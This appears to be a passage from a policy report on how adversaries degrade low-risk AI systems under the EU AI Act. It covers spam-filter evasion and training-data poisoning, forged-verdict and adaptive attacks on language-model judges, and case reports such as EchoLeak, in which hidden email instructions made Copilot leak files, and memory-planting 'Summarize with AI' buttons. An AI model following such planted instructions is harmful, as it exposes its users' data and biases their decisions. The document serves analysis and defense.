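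However, noise makes a filter much less accurate. If the filter in the earlier example, which misses 2% of spam and blocks 0.5% of good mail, reversed one verdict in ten, it would miss 11.6% of spam and block 10.4% of good mail. A more patient attacker could also get around the noise by repeating each test and averaging the results, as Lowd and Meek pointed out. With 10% noise that varies independently between tests, sending each message three times and taking the majority verdict cuts the share of wrong answers to 2.8%. The participants had only 20 tries, which was too few for this approach.

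Ke and colleagues acknowledged that they used paid volunteers as a stand-in for spammers, whom they could not recruit. Professional spammers have more practice and a bigger reward, so they might get more submissions through the noise-free filter than the 23% that the volunteers did.

### Filters that score too few words

Engineers often limit a filter to the most informative words, because a filter with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training data. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed that this limit makes evasion easier. If a filter scores "cash" but not "money", a spammer can replace "cash" with "money" without weakening the message. Earlier models, including Lowd and Meek's, counted such a swap as two changes and so overstated how much the spammer gave up by making it.

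Researchers trained four kinds of classifier on mail from the Enron collection, a public archive of one company's email. Each classifier used between 5 and 1,000 words to judge a message. A simulated attacker then replaced words in the malicious mail with near-identical ones. The classifiers usually needed more words to minimize errors when there was an attacker. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could cause most of the errors.

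The experiment with human participants supports this, since messages were harder to disguise when the filter scored a larger share of their words. Synonyms made up less than 3% of participants' edits, while changes of one or two letters made up more than 45%. A designer who wants to close this gap should therefore focus more on misspellings than on synonyms.

Li and Vorobeychik tried two defenses. One treats a word and its variants as a single feature, which worked well on the Enron mail and poorly on messages from a linguistics mailing list. The other is a Stackelberg game, in which the designer predicts how 100 representative attackers will respond and chooses the filter accordingly. Its filters made fewer errors than Brückner and Scheffer's in every setting tested. But the attackers in the test used the same search method that the designer had planned for, and could make only 5 or 10 queries.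 The experiment shows how much a designer gains by predicting the attacker correctly, but gives little evidence about attackers who search differently.

### Corrupting the training data

Retraining protects a filter against padded spam, but it also trains the filter on mail that adversaries wrote. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), studied attackers who exploit retraining to make a filter block good mail. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organization regularly retrains the filter on all the mail the organization receives, with the attacker's messages correctly labeled as spam.

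The attacker sends messages that contain many ordinary words. The filter learns to treat these words as signs of spam and blocks mail from colleagues and customers who use them. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, the attacker needed to contribute only 1% to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Users might then switch the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

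An attacker can also target a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the message is likely to use. The experiment used 20 good messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker had guessed 30% of a target's words, 60% of the targets no longer passed the filter as good mail.

Nelson and colleagues proposed checking how each message affects accuracy on a small sample before training on it. In a preliminary test, this caught every message from the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the targeted attack, because that attack harms only a message that has not yet arrived. The broad attack may also be easy to notice without a special defense, since at 2% of the messages it contained more than six times as much text as all the other mail combined.

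A provider who watched only the miss rate would not notice either attack, since both make the filter block more good mail but barely change how much spam gets through. The attacks also complicate the advice to update often, because each update gives attackers another chance to corrupt the filter.

### Rewriting spam with language models

Language models have made it easy to write fluent spam that is harder to tell from ordinary mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing messages written by language models resembled legitimate mail more closely than older phishing messages did. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint.

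Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, without retraining them. They used a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The human-written and model-written messages came from different collections, so some of the drop may have other causes.

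A more controlled comparison used the same 1,600 phishing messages and changed only the rewriting method. One method mostly replaced words with synonyms, and another let a language model rewrite freely as long as it kept names and other details consistent.

| Detector | Score after synonym replacement | Score after free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
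| Phishing V3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Free rewriting reduced ScamLLM to guessing, but SpamAssassin did better on it. The phishing that SecureNet and Phishing V3 missed was 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to contain an explicit request to log in. Detection also depended on which language model wrote the phishing. SecureNet recognized only 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while another detector, XGBoost, recognized 87.8%. Chen and colleagues concluded that doing well on one model's phishing does not show that a detector will do well on another's.

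In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025), replacing important words with synonyms also did little damage. The study trained six neural filters, which classified 97% to 99% of Enron messages correctly, and synonyms reduced their accuracy by at most about 4.5 percentage points. Replacing the same words with ones unknown to the filter reduced the accuracy of two filters to 55%, and inserting extra letters reduced it to about 64%. But a reader might not understand the damaged messages either. In the paper's illustration, altering 30% of the letters could turn "localhost" into "lswalhomt".

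Attackers can avoid this problem by making changes that the reader cannot see. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message filters, found that a filter based on the language model BERT coped well with visible alterations but much worse with characters that look the same as the ones they replace. A test limited to visible changes would have missed this weakness.

### Filters built on language models

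A filter can also be a language model that reads the message and gives a verdict. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested 18 fixed attacks on several such systems, using 100 phishing emails. One attack had no effect on a moderation system called Jev but made Llama Guard 3, a purpose-built safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught. Forged text that imitated a verdict from an earlier check got 24% of the phishing past Jev. The same kind of forgery had never worked when Jev was checking users' requests to a chatbot, so Jev's resistance on one task did not carry over to the other.

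The researchers also ran an automated search that adapted its attack to the target. It got 13 to 20 of 50 phishing emails past GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available in 2026, and 6 or 7 of 50 past Jev. A fixed forgery worked better against Jev than the search did, although the two tests used different sets of emails. A single adaptive method may not find a system's worst case.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured how much extra tries help an attacker. A small language model reviewed security alerts and decided which ones to close as harmless. Even without an attack, it wrongly closed 19 of 46 real alerts. An attacker model then rewrote parts of the other 27, seeing only the verdict after each attempt. It got 22% of them closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, about 86% would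 have been closed within eight, so some alerts were much harder to disguise than others.

In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), attackers repeatedly rewrote harmful posts to get past content moderation. Their success rose quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off. A short adaptive test may therefore find much of what a longer test with the same kind of attacker would.

Defenses of language models themselves also tend to look much stronger in fixed tests than in adaptive ones. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), automatically rewriting attacks raised two detectors' miss rates to close to 100%, although only about 16% of the rewritten attacks still worked and were ones a detector confidently misclassified.

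### What a test at release can establish

The AI Act does not require providers to test spam filters, but a provider might cite a low miss rate at release to defend its filter's place in the lowest tier. If that rate comes from a fixed test, it was measured on spam from people who had never studied the filter. Such a rate can be very misleading. The maximum entropy filter had the lower miss rate of the two, but it let through almost everything once a spammer had tested it.

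To be useful, a reported failure rate has to specify how many tries the attacker gets, what they see after each one, and how much they may change the message. The alert-reviewing model had a failure rate of 22% when attackers had one try and 56% when they had eight. A regulator who knew only the first figure would underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker by more than half.

A measurement of a filter's performance goes out of date even if it states the attacker's budget. Retraining can restore the filter's performance, as it did in Lowd and Meek's experiments, and a better rewriting tool can reduce it even if the filter doesn't change. To measure the current risk, a provider would need to repeat the test after release with current tools.

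A bad result would not prove that the tier is wrong, since legislators may have considered even complete failure tolerable. The experiments mainly test whether a filter becomes less effective as adversaries adapt. They show that it can become much less effective if nobody updates it.

### How laboratory attackers differ from real ones

Several of these attackers have better access than a real spammer would. Lowd and Meek's spammer gets a clear verdict on every test message and can send hundreds of thousands of them. A mail provider could notice an account that receives thousands of nearly identical messages and close it. The attacker in the alert experiment was also conspicuous, because more than 80% of its attempts made the model call the alert malicious. The researchers pointed out that a defender can use such failures as a warning.

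Laboratory attackers also don't have to make a profit. An advertisement with every important word misspelled may reach the inbox but sell nothing, and padding can make a message look odd. Experiments that limit the number of changes partly address this problem, but none of the email experiments here measured whether real recipients still responded. The objection is weaker for fraud, because a fluent rewrite could make a fake supplier message more convincing.

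Most of the experiments also attack a single filter that reads text, while a large mail service checks the sender's record, authentication and links as well. Suppose a sender check stops 90% of spam regardless of its text. If an attacker raises the text filter's miss rate from 2% to 50%, the share of spam that gets through both rises from 0.2% to 5%, which is far less than 50% but 25 times as much as before. The sender check gives little protection when a fraudster writes from a hijacked genuine account, which leaves the text filter as almost the only defence.

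Other differences make the laboratory attackers weaker than real ones. The laboratory attackers had 5, 8 or 20 tries in some experiments, and the human participants earned a few dollars at most. A criminal group can spend months on one filter and share what it learns.

Finally, the email experiments count messages, not losses, so even a realistic adaptive test cannot show how much harm a weakened filter would cause.

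## Case reports of low-risk systems turned to harm

Real incidents provide better evidence of harm. Several in 2025 and 2026 involved AI systems that would fall outside the high-risk tier. The adversaries changed the risk of these systems in three ways:

- **Evasion** makes a system miss something, as when a filter delivers disguised spam.
- **Hijacking** makes a system act for the attacker. Text hidden in an email might make an office assistant leak its user's files.
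- **Misuse** means that the attacker uses the system as an ordinary customer, for a harmful purpose. A propagandist might ask a chatbot to write fake documents.

Almost everything spammers do to filters is evasion. The training attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter block its owner's legitimate mail, comes closest to hijacking. Spammers misuse SpamAssassin in a small way when they run their mailings through it to see what it would block.

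The tiers for the cases below are inferences from each system's stated purpose. Some incidents happened before the relevant parts of the AI Act applied, or mainly affected people outside the EU.

### An office assistant that could leak files

Employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, to draft emails, summarize documents and search their company's information. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents among the data Copilot can reach. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024.

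*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyzes a flaw that Aim Security found in Copilot. An attacker with no access to a company's systems could exploit it by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. Its answer then passed confidential data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

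The hijacking depended on getting the email past defenses. Reddy and Gujral assumed that the company had a spam filter and that the filter delivered the email, which was plain text with no malware. Microsoft also had a classifier to detect hidden instructions, which Aim Security evaded by wording the email as an ordinary business request to a human reader.

Copilot would probably be in the limited-risk tier, because Annex III does not list general office work and people interact with Copilot as a chatbot. That could change if Microsoft marketed it for nearly every use without excluding the high-risk ones. The flaw mainly made an undetected fraudulent email more harmful. Without an assistant, such an email does damage only if it fools its reader, but with Copilot it could expose any file the reader was allowed to open.

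Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit because it worked on a live product, though the only demonstrated leak was in the researchers' own tests. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could do and do not measure losses.

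Researchers have found similar flaws before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot from February 2024 that let a phishing email make the assistant collect sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link, which the user still had to click. In 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, a flaw in a ChatGPT research tool that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might not have detected the leak.

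### Buttons that plant recommendations

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. Many assistants now store facts between conversations, so one click could bias their answers for weeks.

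Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 requests designed to make the assistants favor the companies behind them. The requests came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. A free software package produces the buttons used for these requests. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products, but they were still adversaries because they were trying to bias the assistants.

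A general-purpose assistant would normally be in the limited-risk tier. The buttons made biased advice more likely, and the memory feature made its effects last longer. Microsoft found evidence of attempts, but its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation, are hypothetical. The attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported.

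### A support chatbot that reset passwords

Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, promising that it would answer questions and "take action for you" on a growing set of requests (Meta, 2026). Its product page, *Customer support*, lists password resets among those actions. According to SecurityWeek, hackers then took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's chatbot to link the hackers' own email addresses to them, which allowed the hackers to reset the passwords.

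Krebs on Security (2026) identified the chatbot as Meta's "AI support assistant". Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls it High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

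If Meta is right, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse, and the language model contributed little. The attackers approached the chatbot as any customer would, which resembles misuse, but the result was hijacking because the system acted for the attackers against the account owners.

This case has the clearest harm. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. Meta calls its count an upper bound because the rightful owners may have opened some of the accounts. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it. Attackers could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth in the others, though Meta does not know what they read. The Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official briefly displayed pro-Iranian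 images, and hackers reportedly sold some of the stolen accounts.

Customer service chatbots are a standard example of limited risk, and the hijacking would not have changed the tier.

### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT. Both were cases of misuse, in which the operators opened accounts, hid their location and asked the chatbot for help with their work.

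The Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a supposed research center whose local employees apparently did not know who was behind it. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the Bolivian government had to publicly deny a claim, made in one fake recording, that it was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz.

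The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles on the US-Iran war, some of them republished, in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to write pitches to editors and social media comments. The comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, so it probably again falls in the limited-risk tier. Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections, but a customer's political aims do not change the provider's stated purpose. The campaigns caused a different kind of harm, since the victims were members of the public in other countries who may never have used ChatGPT.

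It is unclear how much of this harm ChatGPT caused. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The research center's human employees appear to have written most of its material. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the Russian accounts mostly used the chatbot to write reports to their superiors. Some claims about the campaigns' success come from such reports, whose writers had reason to exaggerate. The fact-checks and official denials are better evidence because they show that false claims had spread far enough for others to respond.

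### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Who found it | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Copilot | Outside researchers | About four months from report to repair |
| Planted recommendations | Microsoft, from links in email | Still continuing when Microsoft published |
| Instagram password resets | Meta, on the day instructions spread online | 44 days until discovery; tool disabled the same day |
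| Iranian articles written with ChatGPT | OpenAI | About 15 months between the first and last known articles |

Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April, completed them in May and published the flaw on 11 June. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning that it runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair it for every customer at once. But customers had to rely on Microsoft to find out whether anyone had used the flaw. In May 2026, Microsoft announced another flaw under the title it had used for EchoLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), though the shared title does not establish that the two flaws worked the same way.

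The abuse of password resets started on 17 April, but Meta did not discover it until 31 May, after which it acted quickly. Krebs on Security reports that instructions spread on Telegram that same day. Meta did not explain in its letter how it found out, but the timing suggests that publicity played a part. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem fixed.

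Simple monitoring, such as a daily count of reset links sent to addresses that did not belong to the account, might have caught this earlier, because that count should always have been zero. Meta later estimated how many users were affected, which suggests it had most of the necessary records all along.

The AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems do not cover chatbots in the limited-risk tier. Meta notified state attorneys general under US data breach laws, which apply when personal data may have been exposed, whether or not the system uses AI. It also notified users, and the 12 June version of its *Notice of security incident* (2026) mentions a bug in the account recovery system. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) likewise used data protection law to open an inquiry into sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. The AI Act's ban on "nudifier" apps now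 also addresses that harm.

EchoLeak did not require a breach report as long as no customer had lost data. The planted recommendations exposed no personal data. OpenAI publishes its reports on influence campaigns voluntarily.

### Sorting mail and acting on it

A spam filter can deliver a message or withhold it. If it delivers a fraudulent one, the fraud still has to fool a person. An assistant that reads the same mailbox may follow instructions in the message before anyone has judged it, and it can do whatever its functions allow. A rough formula separates the factors:

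expected loss = messages sent × chance of delivery × chance the attack then works × loss if it works

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 hostile messages to a company and the filter misses 2% of them. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| What the message attacks | Chance it works once delivered | Loss if it works | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who reads it | 0.1% | €5,000 | €100 |
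| An assistant with access to one employee's files | 2% | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| An assistant with access to a whole department's files | 2% | €50,000 | €20,000 |

The filter performs equally well in all three rows, but the expected loss rises because the company connected an assistant to the mailbox and then gave it more access. Testing the filter alone would not reveal the difference.

In three of the four cases, added functions increased the harm the system could do. Copilot's access to company files made a malicious email more dangerous. Memory extended the effect of a hidden instruction from one answer to many. The power to reset passwords let a support chatbot do more than give bad advice. The systems' stated purposes (office work, general assistance and customer support) could stay the same as these functions were added, and none of those purposes is in Annex III.

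A list of official functions may also understate what a system can do. Copilot could not send emails on its own, but its answers could carry data out of the company. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outsiders separate from internal documents and giving the assistant access only to what it needs. Both measures reduce the damage if an attacker gets past the filters. They also make the assistant less useful, since it might ignore relevant information in a customer's email.

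A provider knows in advance when it will add a new function, but not when spammers will change tactics. Meta could not have predicted when someone would discover the missing check, but it knew when it gave the tool the ability to send reset links. But misuse can also grow without any new function. ChatGPT could already write articles and scripts before these operators asked for them.

### Limits of the evidence

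Incidents become public when they are dramatic, as these four were. OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6 and rates few above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, the first campaigns it had reported as high-impact. Someone who read only about those two would overestimate the typical harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that attackers often combine several platforms and AI models, so one company's report may describe only part of a campaign.

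The cases also give no base rate, because nobody publishes a reliable count of serious incidents or of low-risk systems. Fifty serious incidents would mean a rate of 5% among 1,000 low-risk systems but 0.005% among a million, and a duty to monitor all of them would be much harder to justify at the lower rate. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a database of AI incidents drawn from news reports, but the AI-generated summary of its entry on the planted recommendations (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, whereas Microsoft had counted 50 requests from 31 companies.

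All four cases involve very large companies that have security teams and attract outside researchers and journalists. A small vendor's chatbot could suffer the same attack without anyone noticing. It could also be safer because it is a less attractive target.

The companies wrote much of the evidence themselves, and each had an interest in how its account came across. Meta attributed its incident to a bug outside the AI tool. Microsoft's article on planted recommendations explains how to search for them with the company's own security products. OpenAI assessed the impact of campaigns that had used its own chatbot.

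When an attack leaves few traces, a lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there were none. In EchoLeak, a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft could search its own records, so its statement that it knew of no attacks is stronger evidence than a customer's would be, but outsiders cannot check it.

Only the Instagram case includes a count of possible victims. To calculate a failure rate, readers would also need Meta to publish how many people used the tool to recover their own accounts during the same 44 days.

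## What the AI Act does when a system's risk changes after release

None of the four incidents would have moved the system involved into another tier. The AI Act gives authorities and lawmakers several ways to revise a tier or act against a dangerous system after release, but the limits of each show how fixed the tiers are.

The European Union amended the Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, reduced several others and added a ban. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks each change in its edition of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

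### What applies now

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training, the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, enforcement, and everything else without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material |
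| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |

Lawmakers postponed only the three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems that contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers. The articles on post-market monitoring, incident reports and enforcement are in a later chapter and have applied since August 2026. But the monitoring and reporting duties bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. On the natural reading, nobody owes these duties until December 2027, not even the provider of a tool that sorts CVs.

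The delay may also apply to the Commission's power to revise the high-risk list, because Article 7 is in one of the postponed sections. But Article 97 grants that power for five years from 1 August 2024, so the Commission could argue that it already has the power.

### Revising the high-risk list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or reword one, without new legislation. The use must fall within one of the eight areas already on the list and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. The Commission makes the change by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

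Some of the criteria depend on what happens once a system is in use. The Commission must consider how widely people use a system, how autonomously it acts, and how much harm it has already caused. It could therefore add a use to the list because of its record.

An ordinary mailbox filter could not be added to the high-risk list, because email is not one of the eight areas. A power company's filter comes closer, since critical infrastructure is a listed area, but adding it would be hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of cybersecurity tools.

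The list also classifies systems by use, so if the Commission added mail filtering because some offices run badly outdated filters, Gmail's filter would become high-risk too.

Another problem with Article 7 is that the Commission must consider harm "demonstrated, for example, by reports or documented allegations" to national authorities, but only providers of high-risk systems have to file such reports. For other systems, the Commission depends on journalists, researchers and companies that choose to publish. Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, but a spam filter does not breach the Act by missing spam.

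Under Article 112, the Commission must consider once a year whether to amend Annex III or the list of bans, and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether the annex needs new areas. Only new legislation can add an area. Changing the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50 also requires new legislation, since the Commission has no delegated power over either. The high-risk list is therefore the only tier boundary that can change without a new law, and only within its eight areas.

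### When someone changes a system's purpose

Article 25 covers customers who put a low-risk system to a high-risk use. For example, a company might buy a spam filter and retrain it to reject weak applications in its recruitment mailbox. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties that go with it. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

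This works for customers, who can be identified, but it fits adversaries poorly. A spammer who sends messages to a filter does not change the filter's purpose. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to Copilot comes closer to doing so, and Article 25 does mention any "other third-party". But leaking files is not an Annex III use, and the attacker would not carry out a conformity assessment.

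Providers also change their own systems, as Meta did when it added password resets, but a system's risk tier generally stays the same unless its purpose changes.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. A change in how adversaries behave does not count. For example, software that watches for cheating in exams is a listed high-risk use, and students adapt to it. If they learn to fool it and the provider leaves it unchanged, no substantial modification has occurred.

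The transitional rules may even give providers a reason to leave their systems unchanged. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The European Union explained in 2026 that a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model under this exemption as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

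Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, and for high-risk systems that keep learning, the Act already disregards changes that the provider specified in its first assessment. But a provider who is unsure whether a change is significant has a reason to leave an old model alone. This is the wrong incentive for a classifier under attack, since an unchanged filter falls behind quickly, as the old SpamAssassin releases show.

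### Opting out, and getting caught

A provider can conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this if the system is meant only to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

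The provider must write down the reasoning behind its assessment before release and show it to an authority on request. Under Article 49, it must also register the system in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. The 2026 amendments kept this requirement, which the European Union called crucial for market surveillance and accountability, but deleted two items from each entry to make registration simpler and more proportionate. The Act sets no date by which a provider must repeat the assessment.

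Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale, must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly classified it as not high-risk. The authority can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline, and it can use the EU database to decide which providers to check. Providers face fines if they miss the deadline or misclassified a system to escape the rules.

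Article 80 is the closest the Act comes to a general power to correct a system's tier, but it covers only providers who used the opt-out. It doesn't cover the maker of a spam filter, who never writes an assessment or registers anything because the product was never on the high-risk list. Its wording also excludes a provider that kept its system off the list by describing it misleadingly, though an authority could pursue that provider for failing to meet the high-risk requirements.

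### Acting against a dangerous system

Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the national market.

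But the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, which imposes almost no requirements on a spam filter. When authorities notify other countries, they must say whether the fault lies in a banned practice, an unmet high-risk requirement, a defective technical standard or a missing transparency notice. A filter that spammers have learned to beat fits none of these categories.

Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous, though only if the system is high-risk. Neither article therefore covers a low-risk system that endangers people without breaking a rule. Authorities may find other grounds to act, because Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance law to all AI systems that the Act covers.

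Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on most systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and on systems built into the largest online platforms. That would cover ChatGPT and Meta's support assistant. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to step in. The office has four months to say whether it will, which is longer than the 44 days that the abuse of Meta's password resets lasted. All these powers also depend on a breach of the Act.

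The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. After an alert from its scientific panel, the Commission can evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. These rules concern the model itself, so they might apply to influence campaigns run with ChatGPT but would hardly have helped with a missing check in Meta's account recovery code.

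### The duties that stop at the high-risk tier

From December 2027, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, collecting and analyzing data on how their AI systems perform throughout their lifetime and, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the amended Act instead asks for guidance with a template by September 2027, three months before the first of these rules start to apply.

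Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident severely disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.

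Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The European Union lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Lawmakers knew that assessments go out of date and that adversaries exist, but they put nearly all the remedies in the high-risk tier.

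The reporting deadline would have changed little for Meta, because it starts when the provider finds out, and Meta acted within a day of finding out. The monitoring duty might have mattered more, since Meta could have found the problem in April by simply counting misdirected reset links.

For systems below the high-risk tier, Article 95 provides for voluntary codes of conduct, and the AI Office and member states must encourage companies to apply some or all of the high-risk technical requirements. Those requirements include a risk management system that uses monitoring data, but the articles on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter, so a company could adopt all of the requirements and still have no duty to report incidents. The article also suggests topics for broader codes, such as energy use, staff training and accessibility. The list is open but does not mention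 adversaries. The Commission must evaluate how well the codes work by August 2028.

Judging by the history of spam filters, companies would be most willing to adopt a code for failures that customers can see, which they already have a reason to fix.

### The ban on intimate images made without consent

Lawmakers have expanded the Act's list of prohibited practices after widespread misuse. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

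| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The press reports on DeepNude, an app that turns photos of clothed women into fake nudes |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force with no ban on such systems |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the Act, still without a ban |
| January 2026 | Reports spread that people are using the chatbot Grok to undress real people in photos |
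| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, approves the amendments with the ban |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

That is almost seven and a half years after the first reports, but only about eleven months after the Grok scandal. The change needed a full amendment of the Act, and it probably went faster because a bill was already moving through Parliament for other reasons. There may not be such a bill when the next harm appears.

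How the ban works matters more than its speed. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for such material, which is the usual test of purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

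Foreseeable misuse can make a system illegal under this ban, but it generally does not change a system's tier under Annex III because it is outside the intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells a general photo editor that refuses to undress people. In December the refusals work, and the editor is lawful. In February users discover that a sequence of three innocent-looking requests gets past the refusals every time, and victims report it. The company would probably still comply with the ban if it closed the loophole. But if it ignores the reports, it no longer has the safeguards the ban requires, even though the editor and its stated purpose haven't changed.

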